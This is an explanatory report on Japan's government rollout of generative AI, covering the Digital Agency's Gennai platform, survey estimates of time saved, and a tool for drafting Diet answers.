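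Kono's Digital Agency had a large part in the agreement. The Cabinet Office's *第2回 AI戦略チーム会合 議事要旨* (2023) shows that the agency presented the draft to the AI Strategy Team on the morning of 8 May. The executive committee adopted it in writing the same day, according to the Digital Agency's *The 8th Meeting for the Promotion of a Digital Society Executive Meeting* (2023). The agency's officials then helped run the reporting system, and its parliamentary secretary argued for the September revision.

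Kono's own role in writing the rules is harder to establish. The minutes do not list him at the Team's meetings of 24 April and 8 May, or at the council meeting in September where Ozaki represented the agency. Ministers don't usually attend officials' meetings, and he may well have approved the drafts in his office. But the rules came largely from security standards that applied to every cloud service, and no known record links him to a particular clause.

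## What happened when officials began to use generative AI?

On 26 June 2023, four days after Arab News Japan published Kono's interview, 43 people from 19 ministries and agencies met at the Digital Agency to try out generative AI. The Cabinet Bureau of Personnel Affairs hosted the event and the Digital Agency provided lectures and technical help, according to the agency's *Workshop on the Use of Generative AI to Promote Workplace Reform*. The participants shared ideas for using AI at work, heard a specialist speak, and then tested whether the software could carry out their ideas. They had applied to attend, so they were probably keener on the technology than most of their colleagues. Kono was responsible for the agency and civil service reform at the time, but there is no evidence that the workshop was his idea.

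### The trials of 2023 and 2024

A longer trial ran from December 2023 to March 2024, while Kono was still minister. The Digital Agency gave some officials in central ministries and local governments a web application for chatting with a choice of large language models, the kind of AI model behind ChatGPT. The agency wanted to learn how officials should use generative AI, which services it could improve and how large the gains might be, according to its *In fiscal 2023, we conducted a technology validation for the appropriate use*.

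The trial had two parts. Officials used the chat tool on their own work to see whether it helped, and the agency tested particular tasks one at a time. According to a Digital Agency project sheet from December 2023, the agency was looking for fields where early adoption would make a large difference, and would build applications where necessary.

In May 2024 the agency published a questionnaire of users, a report on each task, a list of prompts and some cases from one of its tests. It left the cases almost unedited because it was still working out how to write such tests and how much testing was enough. That uncertainty was a weakness in a trial meant to estimate gains, because a questionnaire can show whether officials felt the tool helped them, but someone still has to decide what counts as a good enough answer.

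Harada (2024), a former diplomat, in *Applying Generative AI to Drafting of Governmental Answers for Debate*, used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a database of Diet minutes to generate answers to real Diet questions about North Korea. Harada had worked on North Korean affairs at the foreign ministry from January 2003 to March 2005, and compared the generated answers with those the government gave in that period. Their BERTScore, which measures how close two texts are in meaning and is 1 for identical texts, stayed below 0.7. Harada also judged that the drafts plainly missed the nuances such answers need.

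The low score alone is weak evidence, since a good answer could differ from the government's. Harada's own judgement is stronger evidence, but it is one person's view of one very delicate subject, and GPT-3.5 Turbo is now several generations old.

The agency's next trial ran from June 2024, about four months before Kono left office, until after he left. It gave Digital Agency staff recent models and let them enter confidentiality level 2 information. By February 2025, an average of 134 people were using the tools each week, and the agency had about 1,200 staff by that summer. Staff had created 85 AI applications. But in a survey of 117 users, only 12 had built one for themselves, and 8 of those had shared it with their team, according to the Digital Agency's *In fiscal 2024, we conducted technical verification and environmental improvements*.

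The agency thought that events for staff and the wider range of permitted information had increased use. Experts also worked alongside some teams, and 70% of those teams used generative AI or planned to. The obstacles were that some staff saw no need for AI, some had no time or people to spare for it, and some did not know enough to use it well.

### Gennai's first three months

The agency then built Gennai and opened it to all its staff in May 2025. In August, the Digital Agency reported that about 950 of its roughly 1,200 employees had used it by the end of July. They had entered more than 65,000 prompts, or about 70 per user.

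Those totals overstate how popular Gennai was in a typical week. Between 292 and 385 people used it each week, and the average was about 351, or 29% of the staff. Of those who tried it, 178 used it fewer than five times in three months, while 184 used it at least 100 times. Junior officials and specialists from the private sector used it most. Half of the director-level officials did not use it.

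In a survey of 110 employees, 79% said that Gennai made their work more efficient. But 80 of the 110 said they used it every day or several times a week, so the survey overrepresented keen users. One respondent saved about ten minutes each time they turned notes into meeting records. Another saved several hours on each small program for extracting figures from spreadsheets.

Others complained that Gennai presented false information as fact or did not show its sources. Some complained, fairly, that its models were old. In August 2025 staff could choose from Amazon's Nova Lite and two Anthropic models, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A year later the options included Claude Opus 4.8, so the early complaints about quality may no longer apply.

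One complaint was that Gennai's search of past Diet answers missed some recent ones, because some committee minutes took more than a month to appear online. Officials could not always use it to find what a minister had told a committee the week before.

### From one agency to 180,000 officials

The Digital Agency opened Gennai to selected ministries in January 2026, and in May it began a trial for about 180,000 staff across the government. About 100,000 of them had access by 29 May, it said. The agriculture ministry, which had been the first to start a ChatGPT project in 2023, was among the early ministries and had Gennai at its headquarters by the end of March. The economy ministry, whose minister had called for AI-drafted Diet answers in April 2023, was in the last group, which was due to join from June.

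Gennai runs on cloud services that have passed the government's security assessment. It accepts information up to confidentiality level 2, but each ministry decides what its staff may enter. The ministries' rules must fit the government's generative AI guideline, which officials revised in June 2026 to cover more kinds of generative AI.

In May 2023, before an official could enter unpublished notes for a Diet answer into a generative AI tool, the ministry had to find a contracted service and get the AI Strategy Team's consent. Officials can now enter such notes into Gennai, a government tool, if their ministry's rules allow it. Level 3 documents are still excluded.

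By August 2026 Gennai offered more than 40 applications, including tools for researching laws and proofreading official documents. The Digital Agency was also arranging tests of models from the Japanese companies NTT Data, SoftBank, NEC, Fujitsu and Preferred Networks. Kono had wanted Japanese-made AI in 2023, but so had others, and nothing connects him to these contracts.

The largest savings the agency reported came from analysing large amounts of text. It used AI to test more than 20 of the agriculture ministry's hypotheses against about 8,000 replies to a 2025 survey of rice farmers. The agency estimated that this kind of analysis would take one official about two months by hand and about three days with AI. It also used AI to sort 38,000 public comments for a bureau of the land ministry. These are the agency's own figures, and its specialists did much of the work on these projects, so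 an ordinary official using a chatbot would probably save less time.

The agency seems to agree. It found that limited use of chat tools alone had brought little fundamental improvement, according to a case study by Apolitical, a learning network for public servants. In October 2026 the agency added AI agents, which can carry out long sequences of steps that an official has described in writing.

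### The October 2026 survey

On 30 October 2026 the agency published the first survey of the government-wide trial. It had collected 6,439 responses between 21 August and 18 September, including 3,972 from regional offices. It reported that 71.7% of users were satisfied and that Gennai saved an estimated 1.83 hours per person per week.

Both figures cover only the 3,078 respondents who used Gennai at least once a week, as 日本時事新聞's *政府の生成AI「源内」、利用者の71.7％が満足 職員調査で週1.83時間短縮と推計* (2026) pointed out. They made up 48% of respondents. Another 1,687 hardly used Gennai, 325 had registered but never used it, and 1,349 had not registered.

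Of the weekly users, 54.4% saved at least an hour a week, which is about 26% of all respondents. But Jiji Press's *Generative AI Reduces Working Hours for Japan Govt Staff* (2026) reported that over half of respondents saved that much.

The average also rests on the staff's own estimates. Users chose a range for how their weekly working time had changed on the tasks where they used Gennai, and the agency took the middle of each range:

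| Change in weekly working time | Share of weekly users | Hours counted | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved 10 hours or more | 3.2% | 10 | 0.320 |
| Saved 5 to 10 hours | 5.2% | 7.5 | 0.390 |
| Saved 3 to 5 hours | 10.9% | 4 | 0.436 |
| Saved 1 to 3 hours | 35.1% | 2 | 0.702 |
| About the same, or don't know | 44.8% | 0 | 0 |
| Added 1 to 3 hours | 0.6% | −2 | −0.012 |
| Added 3 hours or more | 0.1% | −3 | −0.003 |

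These add up to 1.833 hours, or 110 minutes. The method is reasonably cautious because it counts "don't know" as no saving and caps the top group at ten hours. The bigger uncertainty is that people may misjudge how long a task would have taken without the software, and the agency did not check their answers against work records.

In principle, the figure includes time spent checking, because the question was about the change in total working time. This partly answers the economist's objection from 2023. Of the weekly users, 949 had received inaccurate or unreliable answers and 627 had found it laborious to correct the output, but very few thought that Gennai had lengthened their work overall.

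The most common reason people gave for rarely or never using Gennai, cited by 1,166 of them, was that they did not know how. A further 994 regularly used another AI service, so low use of Gennai does not always mean that an official works without AI. Among the weekly users, 304 had been unsure which information they were allowed to enter.

### Eight hours a month

A saving of 1.83 hours a week is about 8 hours a month (1.83 × 52 ÷ 12 = 7.9). If every minute saved came off overtime, an official who works 100 hours of overtime a month would still work about 92. Working that much overtime for several months would still put the official above the 80-hour warning level.

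Saving eight hours a month, roughly one working day, is still worthwhile. If the respondents not counted in that figure saved nothing, the average across everyone who answered falls to just under 4 hours a month, or a little over 50 minutes a week. The 3.2% who reported saving ten hours or more a week would gain over 40 hours a month, but the published results do not show whether they had the most overtime.

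Saving time on a task did not always shorten the working day. One respondent said that shorter hours had made it possible to raise children without sacrificing family life, but other staff told the agency that they worked about as long as before and spent the saved time on closer study or on work they had previously been unable to take on. Others worried that managers would pass the work of colleagues who could not or would not use AI to those who could.

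### AI drafts of Diet answers

In April 2026, Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto said of using AI to draft Diet answers, "I want to be among the first to use it," according to *Japan Govt to Use AI to Help Draft Parliamentary Responses*. The next month, he told an upper house plenary session that Gennai had drafted the answer he was giving, according to the South Korean outlet Digital Today, which cited the Japanese site ITmedia.

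Mizuho Umemura, a lawmaker from the Sanseito party, had asked Matsumoto how much AI was contributing to officials' work and to that day's answers, and warned that answers should not become formulaic. Matsumoto said it was hard to put a number on AI's share. Staff had drafted his own answer with Gennai and checked the facts, and he had given the final approval.

Matsumoto argued that AI would make answers less formulaic. If staff spent less time drafting, they could spend more time on the content and on detailed checks, and the answers would be more courteous and constructive. Matsumoto had no measurements to support this. Kono had made much the same argument in 2023, though there is no evidence that Matsumoto got it from him.

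The design of the agency's dedicated drafting tool lends some support to Umemura's worry. The agency released a prototype on 30 October 2026, after 102 experienced officials from 16 ministries had joined the project as evaluators. According to Jiji Press's *AI App Aids Japan Govt Workers to Draft Parliamentary Answers* (2026), an official enters a lawmaker's question, and the software analyses its main points and produces several drafts within minutes, based on past government answers and Diet minutes. Drawing on old answers helps a ministry stay consistent, which officials care about a great deal, but it also makes the wording of each new answer closer to that of the last.

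日本時事新聞's *国会答弁の原案、AIが作成支援 デジタル庁が源内で試行開始 来年1月の通常国会で本格提供* (2026) reports that the tool can predict follow-up questions and look for contradictions as well as write first drafts. Officials can also choose a style, such as "policy explanation" or "political judgment". The "political judgment" style comes close to the decision Kono wanted people to spend their time on, which is how far a minister should go.

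AiSeek reported that people remain responsible for checking the drafts because the agency does not guarantee that they are correct. Under the agency's principles for Gennai, drawn up in August 2026, officials should stay expert enough to judge what the AI produces and be able to do important work without it. Junior staff in particular should master the basics, which may be difficult if they learn them by writing first drafts.

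The agency is testing the prototype during the current Diet session and plans to use it fully from the ordinary session in January 2027. A useful measure would be whether officials finish the last answer for a committee earlier than 2:56 a.m., the average in late 2022.
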